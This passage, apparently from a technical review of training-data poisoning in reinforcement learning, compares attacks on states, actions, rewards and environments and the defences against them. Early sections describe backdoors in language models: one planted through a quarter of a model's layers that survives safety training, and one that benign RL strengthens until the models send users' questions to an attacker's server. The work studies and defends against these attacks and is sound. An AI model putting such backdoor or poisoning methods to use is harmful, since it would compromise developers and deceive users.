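Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences. One checks whether each token in a shared answer is among the 50 that the recipient's own model considers most likely. This check stopped the phrase and the code library, but not the false sum, perhaps because "5" is a fairly likely token after "2 + 2 =". It also didn't stop the long answers, which the attacker had generated with the shared model. The check works only if all participants run identical models.

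The other defence uses a separate language model to judge each answer. It stopped the phrase and the library. The false sum spread for about 50 rounds before the honest models unlearned it. The judge still accepted the long answers, because they were correct and contained nothing obviously malicious. In a separate test, it also rejected about a quarter of the good answers. None of the attackers tried to evade either defence, so these results may overstate the protection.

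Participants can also divide up the model. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker control of a quarter of a model's layers, but no access to the training data. The attacker altered those layers' weights to plant a backdoor that cut the share of safe responses from 80 to 6 per cent. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on about 60 per cent of unsafe prompts. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, but Ersoy and colleagues expect the attack to work with reinforcement learning too. This method falls outside the four points of attack because the attacker changes the learner directly.

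### When the starting model is already poisoned

The van starts with no knowledge, but a language model enters reinforcement learning with behaviour it learned earlier. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found that clean reinforcement learning can make a weak backdoor much stronger. They planted the backdoor in Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 during fine-tuning, which taught the models to send a user's question to an outside server that the attacker controlled and to use the reply.

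Before reinforcement learning, the models did this on at most 0.2 per cent of prompts. Afterwards they did it on 40 to 98 per cent of the training prompts and 13 to 30 per cent of unfamiliar ones. The server returned correct answers, so using it earned more reward than the models' own attempts. In one run, Qwen never contacted the server during the first 144 training steps, but by step 300 it contacted the server on almost every prompt.

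The four points of attack don't cover this case, because the attacker poisoned the starting model and left the reinforcement learning data, reward function and training code alone. The environment wasn't entirely clean, however, since the attacker's server stayed reachable throughout. A developer who blocked outside network access during training would have removed the advantage of using that server. The backdoor also had to be strong enough at the start. When Lai and colleagues repeated the training on a model with less poison, the backdoor did not grow.

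In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, clean preference training almost eliminated the backdoor's effect, probably because the two kinds of training rewarded different behaviour. Lai and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to strengthen a planted behaviour only if it earns more reward than the alternatives, and to suppress it if it earns less. Clean preference labels that favour harmless answers would penalise a model for complying with harmful requests, whereas a checker that tests only the final answer rewards a model for getting that answer from the attacker's server.

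A developer who finds no backdoor before reinforcement learning therefore needs to test again afterwards and watch how the model uses its tools during training. General safety filters may not be enough. Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 sampled responses, none of which involved the server. Lai and colleagues also asked a language model to audit the transcripts, and it was right about only one of the 22 it flagged. They think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would probably have noticed the problem.

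## Which point of attack does the most damage under equal conditions?

Most poisoning papers study a single point of attack, so they cannot show whether another would have done more harm. A few studies vary the point of attack while keeping the learner, the task and the attacker's limits as similar as possible. In theory, an attacker who controls rewards can install some policies that an attacker who controls actions cannot, and vice versa. In the broadest experiments on recorded data, false states did the most damage to almost every learner. The learner and the attacker's method of choosing changes affected whether corrupting the current state or the next state did more damage, and how actions and rewards ranked.

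### Rewards against actions, in theory

Rangi and colleagues compare an attacker who falsifies rewards, one who replaces actions, and one who does both. Each attacks an online learner for T episodes and tries to make the target policy look strictly better than every alternative. As in the sublinear reward attacks, none may interfere when the learner takes the target action.

The result depends on whether rewards have limits. Suppose first that every reward, whether true or falsified by the attacker, must lie between 0 and 1. The proof uses an example much like the two-place world, with two states, two actions ("stay" and "move") and episodes of two steps. Staying gives a reward of 0.25 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, and moving gives 1 in either. The attacker wants the learner to always stay, which gives a total reward of 0.5 in an episode that starts in the first state.

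Now suppose the learner moves once and then stays. An attacker who controls rewards can cut the reward for moving no lower than 0 and may not change the 0.6 that follows, so moving is still worth at least 0.6 and the attack fails. An attacker who controls actions can turn "move" into "stay", but this only makes the two choices equal at 0.5. An attacker who controls both can turn "move" into "stay" and report a reward of 0 for it. Moving then appears to be worth 0.25, so the learner stays.

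The combined attacker does not need to know the environment. Whenever the learner departs from the target policy, the attacker replaces its action with the target action and reports a reward of 0. The learner loses at least m on average each time, where m is the smallest average reward of any target action. If the learner's regret grows as √T, the number of replaced actions and the total change to rewards grow as √T/m, ignoring logarithmic factors and episode length. Training for 100 times as many episodes therefore increases both only about tenfold.

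No attack can succeed against every learner if its total tampering, C, grows more slowly than √T. Rangi and colleagues point to a robust algorithm, BARBAR-RL, whose regret is about √T + C². If C grows more slowly than √T, then C² grows more slowly than T, and the learner still approaches the true best policy. Liu and Lai needed only a logarithmic amount of tampering when they replaced actions alone, but their result applies to a particular learner and only to target policies that avoid the worst action. It therefore doesn't cover a target policy that stays in the first state of the example above, where staying is the worst action.

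If rewards have no limits, an attacker can succeed by falsifying them alone. In the example, reporting a reward of −0.2 for moving lowers the total for moving to 0.4. An attacker who doesn't know the environment can estimate average rewards during training and impose penalties large enough to make up for the uncertainty about where each action leads.

| Attacker controls | Rewards limited to 0–1 | Rewards unlimited |
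|---|---|---|
| Rewards | some targets impossible | any target, cost about √T |
| Actions | some targets impossible | some targets impossible |
| Both | any target, cost about √T | any target, cost about √T |

Neither falsifying rewards nor replacing actions is always the stronger attack. In the two-place world, suppose rewards must stay between 0 and 2 and the target is "serve everywhere". Falsifying rewards fails because the reward for travelling from L is already 0 and the attacker may not change the reward for serving at R. Replacing actions works because the attacker can turn travelling into idling. Now suppose the van cannot idle and the target is "serve at L and travel from R". Falsifying rewards works because cutting the reward for serving at R to 0 makes serving there worth 8.1, compared with 9 for travelling. An attacker who can only replace actions can do no better than a tie.

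Two assumptions affect these results. First, the proof requires every target action to have an average reward above 0, which Rangi and colleagues treat as a technicality for breaking ties. In the two-place world, this excludes the policy "idle everywhere", which even the combined attacker could not make the learner adopt. Second, the rules bar the attacker from tampering with target actions, even in states that the target policy never visits. If every episode in the two-state example began in the first state, a successful attack would keep the learner there. The attacker could then cut the reward for staying in the second state from 0.6 to 0.4, along with the rewards for moving, and would need to do so less and less often. The rule that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use for sublinear reward attacks would allow this.

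### Switching between points of attack

Sun and colleagues tested whether combining points of attack also helps against deep reinforcement learning agents. Their victims collect a batch of experience, update their policy, and use the new policy to collect the next batch. The attacker can alter the states, actions or rewards in a batch before the update. Its budget limits how many batches it may poison, and its "power" limits how much it may change each one.

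The attacker's problem has two levels. At the upper level, the attacker picks the poison, knowing that the learner will then pick, at the lower level, the policy that looks best on the poisoned batch. The problem is also sequential, because each policy produces the data for the next update. An attacker who doesn't know the environment cannot solve the problem in full, so Sun and colleagues split it into two decisions.

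The first is how to poison the current batch. The attacker simulates the learner's next update and adjusts the poison in small steps until the resulting policy is as bad as possible. It estimates how bad a policy is, without running it, using its own value network. This network is trained on the true experience, which the attacker sees before altering it, while the learner's value network is trained only on the altered experience.

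The second decision is when to attack. Sun and colleagues define the stability radius of an update as the smallest attack power that would change the resulting policy by more than a set amount in at least one state, so an update with a small radius is vulnerable. In practice, the attacker prepares poison for every batch at full power and measures how far the resulting policy would be from the one a clean update would produce. It uses the poison only if that distance ranks high among those seen so far. With 100 poisonings left and 500 batches to go, for example, it attacks when the distance is in the top 20 per cent.

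The experiments covered four policy-gradient learners (a basic version, A2C, ACKTR and PPO) and five simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to running on two legs, with results averaged over ten random seeds. Carefully chosen poison lowered the learners' rewards more than random interference did, and also choosing when to apply it lowered them further in almost every case.

Sun and colleagues let the attacker poison states, actions or rewards in each batch, choosing whichever would change the policy most. This hybrid attacker did significantly more damage than one limited to a single point of attack. A learner's weakest point therefore seems to change during training, although the paper's only evidence for this is one comparison.

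The hybrid attacker also had an advantage, because it needed access to all three kinds of data. Each kind had its own limit on the attack's power. For rewards, power is the root-mean-square change across the batch. For actions chosen from a short list, a power of 0.1 lets the attacker change up to 10 per cent of them. For states, power depends on the distance between the true and false values. These limits are not necessarily equivalent, so the choice of limits influences which point of attack looks weakest.

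### Thirty per cent of the records

In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic comparison for offline learners. They used recordings of three simulated robots (Half-Cheetah, Walker and Hopper). In each test they altered one field in 30 per cent of the records, trained several learners on the altered data, and measured how well the agents performed in the clean environment.

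The four fields were the current state, the action, the reward and the next state. Yang and colleagues call a change to the next state "dynamics corruption". Under this report's definitions, this is a form of state poisoning, because the environment that produced the recordings never changed. The comparison therefore leaves out environment poisoning.

In the random version, noise moved each component of a state, action or next state by up to one standard deviation of that component. The adversarial version had the same limit, but an attacker used a trained agent's value estimates to choose the most harmful change. For rewards, the adversarial version reversed the sign. The table gives average scores over the three robots, with the random version first. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 matches an expert.

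| Learner | States | Actions | Rewards | Next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 22 / 23 | 26 / 12 | 24 / 24 | 24 / 24 |
| EDAC | 1 / 12 | 77 / 33 | 15 / 40 | 1 / 1 |
| MSG | 2 / 7 | 38 / 22 | 20 / 27 | 7 / 0 |
| CQL | 24 / 48 | 51 / 19 | 58 / 38 | 10 / 1 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 34 / 34 | 63 / 31 | 59 / 58 | 19 / 9 |
| Robust implicit Q-learning | 39 / 52 | 73 / 54 | 71 / 65 | 58 / 54 |

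False next states ruined the performance of the pessimistic learners EDAC, MSG and CQL. Random noise in the current state was about as harmful to EDAC and even more harmful to MSG. Both learners were already very sensitive when only 10 per cent of the records were corrupt.

Plain imitation lost an average of 0.4 per cent under random corruption. That figure makes it look more robust than it is, because imitation copies actions and never uses rewards or next states, so half of the tests could not affect it. It also scored badly before any corruption. When an attacker chose the false actions, its average score fell to 12.

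Across all three robots, noise in the current state left implicit Q-learning with little more than half the score it had under noise in actions or rewards. Yang and colleagues describe the algorithm as resilient to everything except false next states, which is fair for Hopper but not for the three robots together.

Where actions rank depends on whether the changes are random or adversarial. Random noise in actions harmed implicit Q-learning less than random noise in any other field. Adversarial changes to actions, with the same maximum size, halved its score and did slightly more damage than adversarial changes to states.

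### Why false next states do so much harm

Implicit Q-learning first estimates values using only actions that appear in the data. It then imitates those actions, giving more weight to the ones that did better than expected. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the algorithm's robustness to this second stage.

They also prove a bound on how much corruption can reduce the value of the policy it learns. Apart from ordinary imitation error, the loss is at most

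(2R / (1 − γ)²) · √(Mζ / N)

where R is the largest possible reward, M measures how well the data cover the relevant behaviour, N is the number of records and ζ is the total corruption. Errors that come from false rewards and next states count towards ζ in full. False states and actions count only through a logarithm: if they make an action look 1,000 times as common as it was, they add ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

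The bound shrinks with more data only if ζ grows more slowly than N. In the experiments the corrupt share was fixed at 30 per cent, so more data would not have shrunk the bound. The proof also assumes that the learner has already found the correct values, but false next states interfere with finding them.

The target for each Q-value, r + γV(s′), depends on the recorded next state, s′. If noise turns s′ into a state that the robot would never reach, the network's estimate of V(s′) may be very inaccurate. Yang and colleagues found that false next states gave the targets a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution, while false rewards barely changed the distribution's shape. Agents generally scored lower when the tails were heavier.

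Extreme targets matter because the learner minimises squared errors. An error of 100 counts 10,000 times as much as an error of 1, so a few bad records can dominate the update. Yang and colleagues replaced the squared error with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. If the loss becomes linear at an error of 1, an error of 1 adds 0.5 to the loss and an error of 100 adds 99.5, which is 199 times as much.

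The repaired learner has two other changes. The standard learner trains two Q-networks and uses the lower estimate, which normally reduces the influence of corrupt records. But when the targets are heavy-tailed, repeatedly taking the minimum can drive the values down without limit. The repaired learner instead trains three to five networks and uses a low or middle quantile of their estimates. It also rescales the states so that no component dominates because of its units.

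The repair raised the average score under random false next states from 19 to 58, and the Huber loss contributed most when all four fields were corrupt at once. After the repair, corrupting the current state did the most damage. Yang and colleagues suggest that noise in the current state creates a mismatch between the states in the data and those the agent meets later.

The improvement may be smaller in practice. The number of networks, the quantile and the switching point of the Huber loss varied with the robot and the corrupted field. A defender who didn't know which field an attacker had altered could not choose these settings to match it.

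### Learning offline, then online

Developers often train an agent on recorded data (offline) and then let it improve through its own experience (online). He, Ye and colleagues studied corruption in both phases in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025). They altered 30 per cent of the offline records and gave each online trajectory a 50 per cent chance of corruption. They let the agent see the true environment while it acted and corrupted its experience when it was stored.

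The table shows average scores for the same three robots under random corruption. The first column gives scores for the robust version of implicit Q-learning after offline training. The second gives its scores after it simply continued training online, and the third gives scores for the new method, RPEX.

| Corrupted field | After offline training | Same learner continues online | RPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
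| States | 43 | 23 | 42 |
| Actions | 68 | 65 | 103 |
| Rewards | 66 | 70 | 92 |
| Next states | 56 | 62 | 64 |

Corrupt states did the most damage here. They nearly halved the score of the learner that simply continued training. Even RPEX only matched its starting score, though it improved on that score when any other field was corrupted.

He and colleagues trace part of the problem to heavy tails in the policy. Corrupt data can leave small probabilities on many bad actions. This matters little in an offline test, where the agent takes the most likely action, but an agent that explores by sampling from its policy will sometimes take a bad one. Corrupt rewards were especially harmful in this respect, although they had hardly affected the tails of the value targets in the earlier study.

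RPEX keeps the offline policy fixed, trains a second policy, and chooses between the actions they suggest. It penalises an action whose estimated value is lower than the state's. The penalty is the shortfall divided by the action's probability, so a shortfall of 2 gives a penalty of 4 if the probability is 50 per cent, but 200 if it is 1 per cent. This makes rare, bad actions even rarer. Some of the method's other settings again depended on which field was corrupted.

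### Which records the attacker picks

Most of these experiments corrupt records at random. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu, Zhao and Li, 2025) shows how much the choice of records matters. Its attacker measures each record's temporal-difference error, the gap between the current Q-value and its target, because records with large errors have more influence on learning.

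The attacker has a fixed budget for the sum of the squared changes, and maximises the total obtained by multiplying each change by the size of that record's error and adding the results. This total is highest when each change is proportional to the size of the error. Suppose four records have errors of 3, 1, 1 and 1 and the budget is 12. Equal changes of about 1.73 give a total of 10.4, while changes of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give 12.

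At the most damaging setting on the walking robot, conservative Q-learning (CQL) scored 3,718 without an attack. Random noise cut this to 3,152, and harmful changes to randomly chosen records cut it to 2,129. An attack that targeted high-error records, with a fixed limit on the change to each record, reduced the score to 929, and the new attack reduced it to 681. Across four learners and seven settings, the new attack did more damage than the fixed-limit version in 27 of 28 cases. Implicit Q-learning lost the least, falling from 1,779 to 1,197.

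The same learner can therefore appear robust or fragile depending on where the changes fall. A study that finds random noise in one field harmless has not tested what a careful attacker could do with that field. Qiu and colleagues describe their attack as hard to detect but report no detection experiments.

### Are equal changes equal?

Yang and colleagues used different scales for changes to states and rewards, and even changes of one standard deviation to each would not be directly comparable, because the two are different quantities. They found that small random changes to rewards tended to have little effect on offline learners, so they replaced the chosen rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30. If they had used one standard deviation throughout, corrupting rewards would have looked less harmful than it does in the table. Even with this larger change to rewards, false next states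 did more damage than false rewards to every learner except the imitator.

The fields also differ in size. In Half-Cheetah, the state has 17 numbers, the action has six and the reward has one, so noise in the state changes 17 times as many numbers per record as noise in the reward.

Changing the scale of the attacks can reverse their ranking. Karpoora Sundara Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, corrupted demonstrations for four simulated robots and found that false actions harmed existing learners most, whereas Yang and colleagues had found random noise in actions relatively mild. But the newer study used action noise with a standard deviation of 80 per cent of the typical range of actions, and state noise of only 5 per cent of a standard deviation. Its ranking may be due more to those two noise levels than to any difference between corrupting actions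 and corrupting states.

The proposed defence uses a small set of demonstrations that someone has already checked. A classifier learns to tell these from the main dataset, and the learner gives more weight to trajectories that resemble the checked ones. A trajectory that the classifier gives a 60 per cent probability of belonging to the checked set gets a weight of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and one with a 10 per cent probability gets about 0.11. On Half-Cheetah, the defended imitator kept a return above 10,000 when every trajectory in the main dataset had false actions, while an ordinary imitator fell to about 2,500. The paper's theory cannot explain this result, because the main dataset had no clean trajectories for the weighting to recover.

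Counting altered records avoids comparing units, but it hides the size of each change. Suppose an offline van has 100 records of each state-action pair, and an attacker wants it to serve at L. Any of these changes would be enough:

- **Next states:** in 45 records of serving at L, show the van arriving at R.
- **Actions:** in 43 records of travelling from R, change the label to "serve".
- **Rewards within the normal range:** in 45 records of serving at R, cut the reward from 2 to 0.
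- **Rewards without a limit:** in one record of serving at R, change the reward from 2 to −87.

The fields look about equally vulnerable in the first three, but rewards look more than 40 times as vulnerable in the last, although the learner and the goal are the same. As in the theory of Rangi and colleagues, the comparison depends on whether rewards have limits.

### Guarantees for any altered record

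A defender usually doesn't know which field an attacker will choose, but a certified defence guarantees a minimum level of performance against every attack below a certain size. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measure size by the number of records an attacker adds, removes or alters, so changing one reward counts the same as rewriting the whole record.

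The guarantee has two versions. The first counts individual transitions, which suits attacks that edit data after collection. The second counts whole trajectories, which suits attacks during collection, when changing one step can alter the rest of the trajectory.

The method borrows from differential privacy, a technique for training on sensitive data without revealing much about any one record. It adds random noise during training, so that a limited number of changes to the data can only slightly alter the probability of any outcome. If b is the highest possible return, the average return after an attack is at least

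e^(−ε) · (clean average return − bδ)

ε and δ measure how much the attacker's changes can affect the outcome. More noise reduces that effect, and more altered records increase it. Suppose noisy training still gives the van an average return of 18, the highest return is 20, ε is 0.5 and δ is 0.001. The van's average return under attack is then guaranteed to be at least about 10.9. Since "serve everywhere" is worth only 10, no attack of the permitted size could make the van reliably adopt it, whichever fields the attack altered.

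A second certificate covers individual decisions. The developer trains 50 agents with different random noise and chooses each action by majority vote. If the winning action has a large enough lead, no attack up to a certain size can change the result in that state.

The noise reduces ordinary performance. In the Atari game Freeway, a DQN agent's average score fell from 20.1 to 16.6 at the middle noise level. In return, its decisions could withstand changes to about 59 trajectories on average, compared with 10 for COPA, an earlier certified defence, at a similar score. In Breakout, the advantage was much smaller (7.6 trajectories against 6.6).

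Liu and colleagues also report that their method guarantees at least half of the normal return in Freeway with 7.17 per cent of trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008 per cent for COPA. The dataset has 976 trajectories, so 7.17 per cent is about 70 of them. But 0.008 per cent is less than a tenth of one trajectory, so that figure may be a fraction printed as a percentage, in which case COPA's limit would be about eight trajectories. The guarantees also cover different returns. COPA's applies to the return of particular runs, cut to 400 steps in Freeway, while the new method's applies to the policy's average return.

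The certificates cover far smaller attacks than those in the experiments. At the same noise level in Freeway, an average decision was certified safe against changes to about 145 individual transitions out of two million, or 0.007 per cent, whereas Yang and colleagues altered 30 per cent. A learner may well withstand much more poisoning than its certificate covers, but beyond that limit a developer can rely only on test results, which vary with the field the attacker chooses.

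## Why are the published results hard to compare?

Published test results are hard to compare because researchers give the same attack different names, measure its size in different units and disagree about what counts as success. Some of these differences are only in wording, but others can reverse a ranking of attacks.

### Rival classifications

Sun and colleagues classify attacks in two ways in one paper. In the main text, they sort attacks by which part of the training data the attacker alters: states, actions or rewards. In an appendix, they sort them by whether the attacker changes what the agent observes, the MDP itself, or the "executor", which carries out the agent's actions. Liu and Lai use almost the same three groups as the appendix and call them observation, environment and action poisoning. Neither grouping has a separate category for rewards. A false reward signal counts as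 an attack on observations, and a changed reward function as an attack on the environment.

Surveys tend to sort attacks differently. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) divides them into attacks on states, actions, rewards and the model, meaning the agent's network. In October 2025, Wu and colleagues listed five targets in their introduction: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. But their classification uses the same four categories as the earlier survey and puts changes to the environment under the state space. Ilahi and colleagues do this too, because changing the environment alters what the agent perceives. Their examples include obstacles added to a robot's map and an opponent whose movements confuse the agent.

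That reasoning suits a finished policy, which reacts only to what it perceives. During training, the same reasoning groups together attacks that teach the agent different things. For example, a van at R that observes L still gets a reward of 2 for serving, while a van that can't leave L because the road is blocked gets 1.

The word "state" is ambiguous. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses "state attack" for an attack that moves the environment into a different state, such as towing the van from R back to L. It calls a false report of the van's location an "observation attack". Yang and colleagues use "dynamics" for false next states in recorded data.

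The table shows how five of these schemes would classify four changes to the two-place world. The subsidy is money that the attacker secretly gives customers at L, so that each serving really brings in more.

| Scheme | False report of location | Blocked road | False reward signal | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues (appendix) | observation | MDP | observation | MDP |
| Liu and Lai | observation | environment | observation | environment |
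| Ilahi and colleagues | state | state | reward | reward |
| Wu and colleagues | state | state | reward | state or reward |
| McMahan and colleagues | observation | state | reward | reward |

These choices affect which attacks appear most studied. Both surveys conclude that most attacks target states. In the summary table of Ilahi and colleagues, 21 of 28 papers are labelled "state" and three "reward". But half of the 28 papers cover only attacks on finished policies. Of the 14 that cover attacks during training, nine are labelled "state", three "reward" and two "action". One of those nine presents TrojDRL, a backdoor attack that also changes rewards. By contrast, the review in the preference-poisoning paper of May 2026 cites more work on rewards than on all other points of attack combined.

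### One attack, several labels

The 2019 attack by Ma and colleagues shows how the meanings of attack labels shift. Their attacker edits the rewards in a finished dataset, and the learner then builds a model from that dataset. The attacker never alters the environment or intercepts a live signal.

Liu and Lai accurately call this attack reward poisoning against batch learning. In their review of earlier work, Sun and colleagues group it with attacks on the reward signals that the environment sends to the agent, and in their appendix they cite it as an example of changing the MDP's reward function. The attacker needs only the dataset and the learner's estimation method to work out the MDP the learner will estimate, which may be far from the true one when there is little data. Sun and colleagues, however, say that the attacker knows the true environment.

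*Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Demontis, Gupta and colleagues (2022), gives the victim of this attack another label, "on-policy". The term describes learners that keep collecting new data with their current policy, but this victim collects no data at all.

Some of these labels are interchangeable for predicting what the agent will learn. A learner that averages its rewards reaches the same estimate whether someone edited 100 records of serving at L or customers really paid more while the data were recorded. But a defender could detect the edits, though not the payments, by checking the original log.

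Two tables that classify Rakhsha and colleagues' work on environment poisoning don't list it as an attack on the environment. Ilahi and colleagues say in their text that the attacker can change both rewards and transitions, but their table lists only rewards. Demontis and colleagues list rewards, actions and states, although their survey has a separate symbol for changes to the environment. Anyone who searched either table for attacks on the environment would miss the main theory on the subject.

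### How the unit of cost changes the ranking

Researchers also measure the extent of an attack in different ways. Zhang and colleagues limit the size of each change to a reward. Ma and colleagues combine all the changes into one number, and Rakhsha and colleagues measure a weighted distance between the true MDP and the poisoned one. Liu and Lai count replaced actions, and Sun and colleagues count poisoned training iterations. Yang and colleagues, like most researchers who study backdoors, report the share of the data that the attacker altered.

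The four reward changes that keep the van at L show how much this matters. Earlier, they were just large enough to break a tie between staying and leaving. To be sure a no-regret learner will settle at L, the attacker needs a clear margin, so suppose staying must be worth 1 more than leaving. The attacker can then raise the reward for serving at L by 0.9, cut the reward for serving at R by 1, cut the reward for travelling from L by 9, or combine all three changes at 0.45 each.

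Suppose the van trains for 1,000 episodes of 50 steps. Under each of the four attacks, each episode in which the van drives straight to R and serves there adds 1 to its regret. If its total regret is 100 and all of it comes from such episodes, the van leaves L in 100 episodes and stays at L in the other 900.

| Change | Largest change | Steps altered | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 0.45 | 50,000 | 22,500 |
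| Raise "serve" at L | 0.9 | 45,000 | 40,500 |
| Cut "serve" at R | 1 | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Cut "travel" at L | 9 | 100 | 900 |

If we measure attacks by their largest single change, the three-way attack is the smallest and the penalty on travelling is the largest. Measuring by the number of altered steps exactly reverses that order. Measuring by the total change almost reverses it, except that the three-way attack is still smaller than raising the reward at L.

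Attacks can rank differently for online and offline learners even when they are measured in the same unit. Suppose a van learns offline from 100 records of each state-action pair. The changes then add up to 135 for the three-way attack, 90 for raising the reward at L, 100 for cutting the reward at R and 900 for the penalty on travelling. The penalty now has the largest total by this measure too, because the dataset contains as many records of travelling as of serving. A van that learns online soon stops travelling, so the attacker seldom has to apply the penalty.

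The results also depend on the length of the experiment. If the van's regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, 100,000 episodes bring only 1,000 departures from L. The penalty then affects 0.02 per cent of steps, compared with 0.2 per cent in the shorter run, while the three-way attack still alters every step. The penalty attack therefore seems ten times as efficient in the longer run, although the attacker has done nothing differently.

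Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for recorded data. Their upper bound on the size of the smallest successful attack grows in proportion to the number of records if the attacker adds up the changes, with the square root of that number if the attacker takes the root of the sum of squares, and not at all if only the largest change counts. In the two-place world, raising the reward for serving at L by 0.9 in each of 100 records is an attack of size 90, 9 or 0.9 by these three measures. With 10,000 records, the size is 9,000, 90 or 0.9.

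### Converting between units

Some conversions need only arithmetic. For example, multiplying the number of altered steps by the largest change gives an upper limit on the sum of the changes. But a reader who has only the sum can't work out the other two figures.

The "power" limit that Sun and colleagues set for each poisoned iteration allows an even wider range of attacks. For rewards, power is the root-mean-square change over a batch, so in a batch of 2,000 steps, a power of 0.1 allows the squared changes to add up to 20. In one poisoned iteration at full power, the attacker could change every reward by 0.1, for a total change of 200, or change a single reward by about 4.5.

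Comparing attacks at different points requires deciding how much each kind of change counts. In the two-place world, an attacker who turns every "travel" at L into "idle" also makes staying worth 1 more than leaving. If the van tries to leave once in each of 100 episodes, this attacker replaces 100 actions, while the penalty on travelling requires 100 false rewards totalling 900. Which attack is smaller depends on whether it is easier to interfere with the van's engine or with its takings, and a formula can't determine that.

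Rakhsha and colleagues explicitly weight changes to rewards and transitions when they measure an attacker's effort. With the weights in their experiments, blocking the road out of L takes far less effort than imposing a penalty of 8 on travelling. The order would reverse if the weight on transitions were more than 4.5 times the weight on rewards, and someone attacking a real road might well set it that high.

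### What "black-box" leaves out

Two attacks with the same label may need very different knowledge. Liu and Lai's black-box attacker initially knows neither the environment nor the learner's algorithm, but sees every state, action and reward. Demontis and colleagues would call this attacker "gray-box", a term they use for attackers with partial knowledge, such as one who can observe states and rewards but lacks details of the algorithm.

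The black-box attacker in Sun and colleagues' experiments knows which algorithm the learner runs, which would also make it a gray-box attacker under Ilahi and colleagues' definitions. In their appendix, Sun and colleagues instead compare the black-box attacker of supervised learning to their "tapping" attacker, who doesn't know the algorithm.

The term "white-box" is no clearer, since two attackers described this way may have no knowledge in common beyond what they observe of the interaction. Sun and colleagues' white-box attacker knows the learner's algorithm and current policy but not the environment. Liu and Lai's α-portion attack, which they also call white-box, requires full knowledge of the environment but works against any learner with sublinear regret.

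In their 2019 work on falsified costs, which Ilahi and colleagues summarise, Huang and Zhu used a finer scale for the attacker's knowledge. An "omniscient" attacker has all the information up to the present. A "peer" attacker knows what the agent knows but not the transition probabilities, an "ignorant" one knows only the past cost signals, and a "blind" one knows nothing. These terms are more precise than "black-box", but few later researchers have adopted them.

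An attacker's knowledge of a system is also separate from its access to that system. Liu and Lai's black-box attacker can replace any action before it reaches the environment, which may require deeper access to a robot than reading its source code would.

### Which learner, and what counts as success

The published guarantees cover different learners. Ma and colleagues' proof applies to a learner that estimates a model in a particular way, from data that include every state-action pair at least once. Liu and Lai's results cover any online learner whose regret is low enough. If a small amount of poisoning is enough to mislead the first learner, that is weak evidence about how much the second would require, because the second may never visit some of the states.

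Researchers also test for success in different ways. Suppose the target policy is "serve everywhere". After training, the van serves at L, but it would travel if it ever found itself at R. The verdict on this attack depends on the test:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the target policy best by a margin in every state? (Ma and colleagues) | no |
| How many of the van's steps depart from the target policy? (Liu and Lai) | none |
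| In what share of states has the van learned the target action? | half |
| How much reward does the van lose? | 8 out of 18, or 44 per cent |

Liu and Lai's exchange attack also passes the second test but does no immediate harm, since the van still earns 18.

Sun and colleagues prove a partial conversion from a change in policy to a loss of reward. Suppose the clean and poisoned policies differ by at most δ in every state, measured by total variation distance (half the sum of the differences between the probabilities they give to each action). The loss of reward is then at most

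4δ²γA/(1 − γ)² + 2δ · Σ g(s)A(s)

Here A(s) is the largest difference between the clean policy's value at s and the Q-value of any action there, A is the largest A(s) over all states, and g(s) is the discounted number of visits to s. For the van's best policy, A(s) is 1.8 at L and 3.8 at R, and g(s) is 1 at L and 9 at R. If δ is 0.01, the van loses at most about 0.86 of its 18. If δ is 0.1, the bound is 20.9, which is uninformative because it is more than the van could earn. The conversion is therefore useful only for small changes in policy.

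Average reward can also hide the harm that matters most. A car that crashes once in a hundred trips may lose little average reward, so Demontis and colleagues recommend that tests on driving agents also report collisions, time to collision and traffic violations.

A backdoor attack has to be judged on both how often the trigger works and how well the agent performs without it. Even with both results, a comparison within one paper may reflect the attackers' access more than the quality of their methods. Rathbun and colleagues found that SleeperNets did slightly better than Daze on the Atari games, but the SleeperNets attacker had full control over rewards, which a malicious supplier of simulators would not have.

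It is also hard to compare how much the two attacks interfere with training. Besides inserting triggers, Daze disrupts the steps after the agent disobeys one, and a poisoning rate that counted only triggers would leave out those steps.

### Sun and colleagues: one optimisation problem

Several groups have tried to describe all these attacks in a common way. Sun and colleagues write the attacker's task as a single optimisation problem. The attacker chooses how to poison the present and future batches so as to minimise

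Σ λⱼ · L(πⱼ₊₁)

where πⱼ₊₁ is the policy the learner will have after update j, L measures how far that policy is from the attacker's goal, and the weight λⱼ sets how much the attacker cares about that update. An attacker interested only in the finished agent would set every weight but the last to zero. For an untargeted attack, L is the agent's expected reward. For a targeted attack, it is the distance to the target policy. The attacker must also predict how the learner will respond to each poisoned batch, poison no more than a fixed number of batches, and stay within the power limit for each.

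This covers targeted and untargeted attacks, attackers with different knowledge, and changes to states, actions or rewards. The appendix extends it to changes in the MDP. It could also describe an offline learner as one that makes a single update.

The framework doesn't solve the problem of units, because power is measured differently at each point of attack. It also doesn't require a backdoored agent to behave normally without the trigger, although L could be extended to include this requirement. The framework defines the best attack, but Sun and colleagues consider the full problem too hard to solve directly, so their algorithm chooses the poison for one batch at a time.

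### The autonomous-driving survey: a common description

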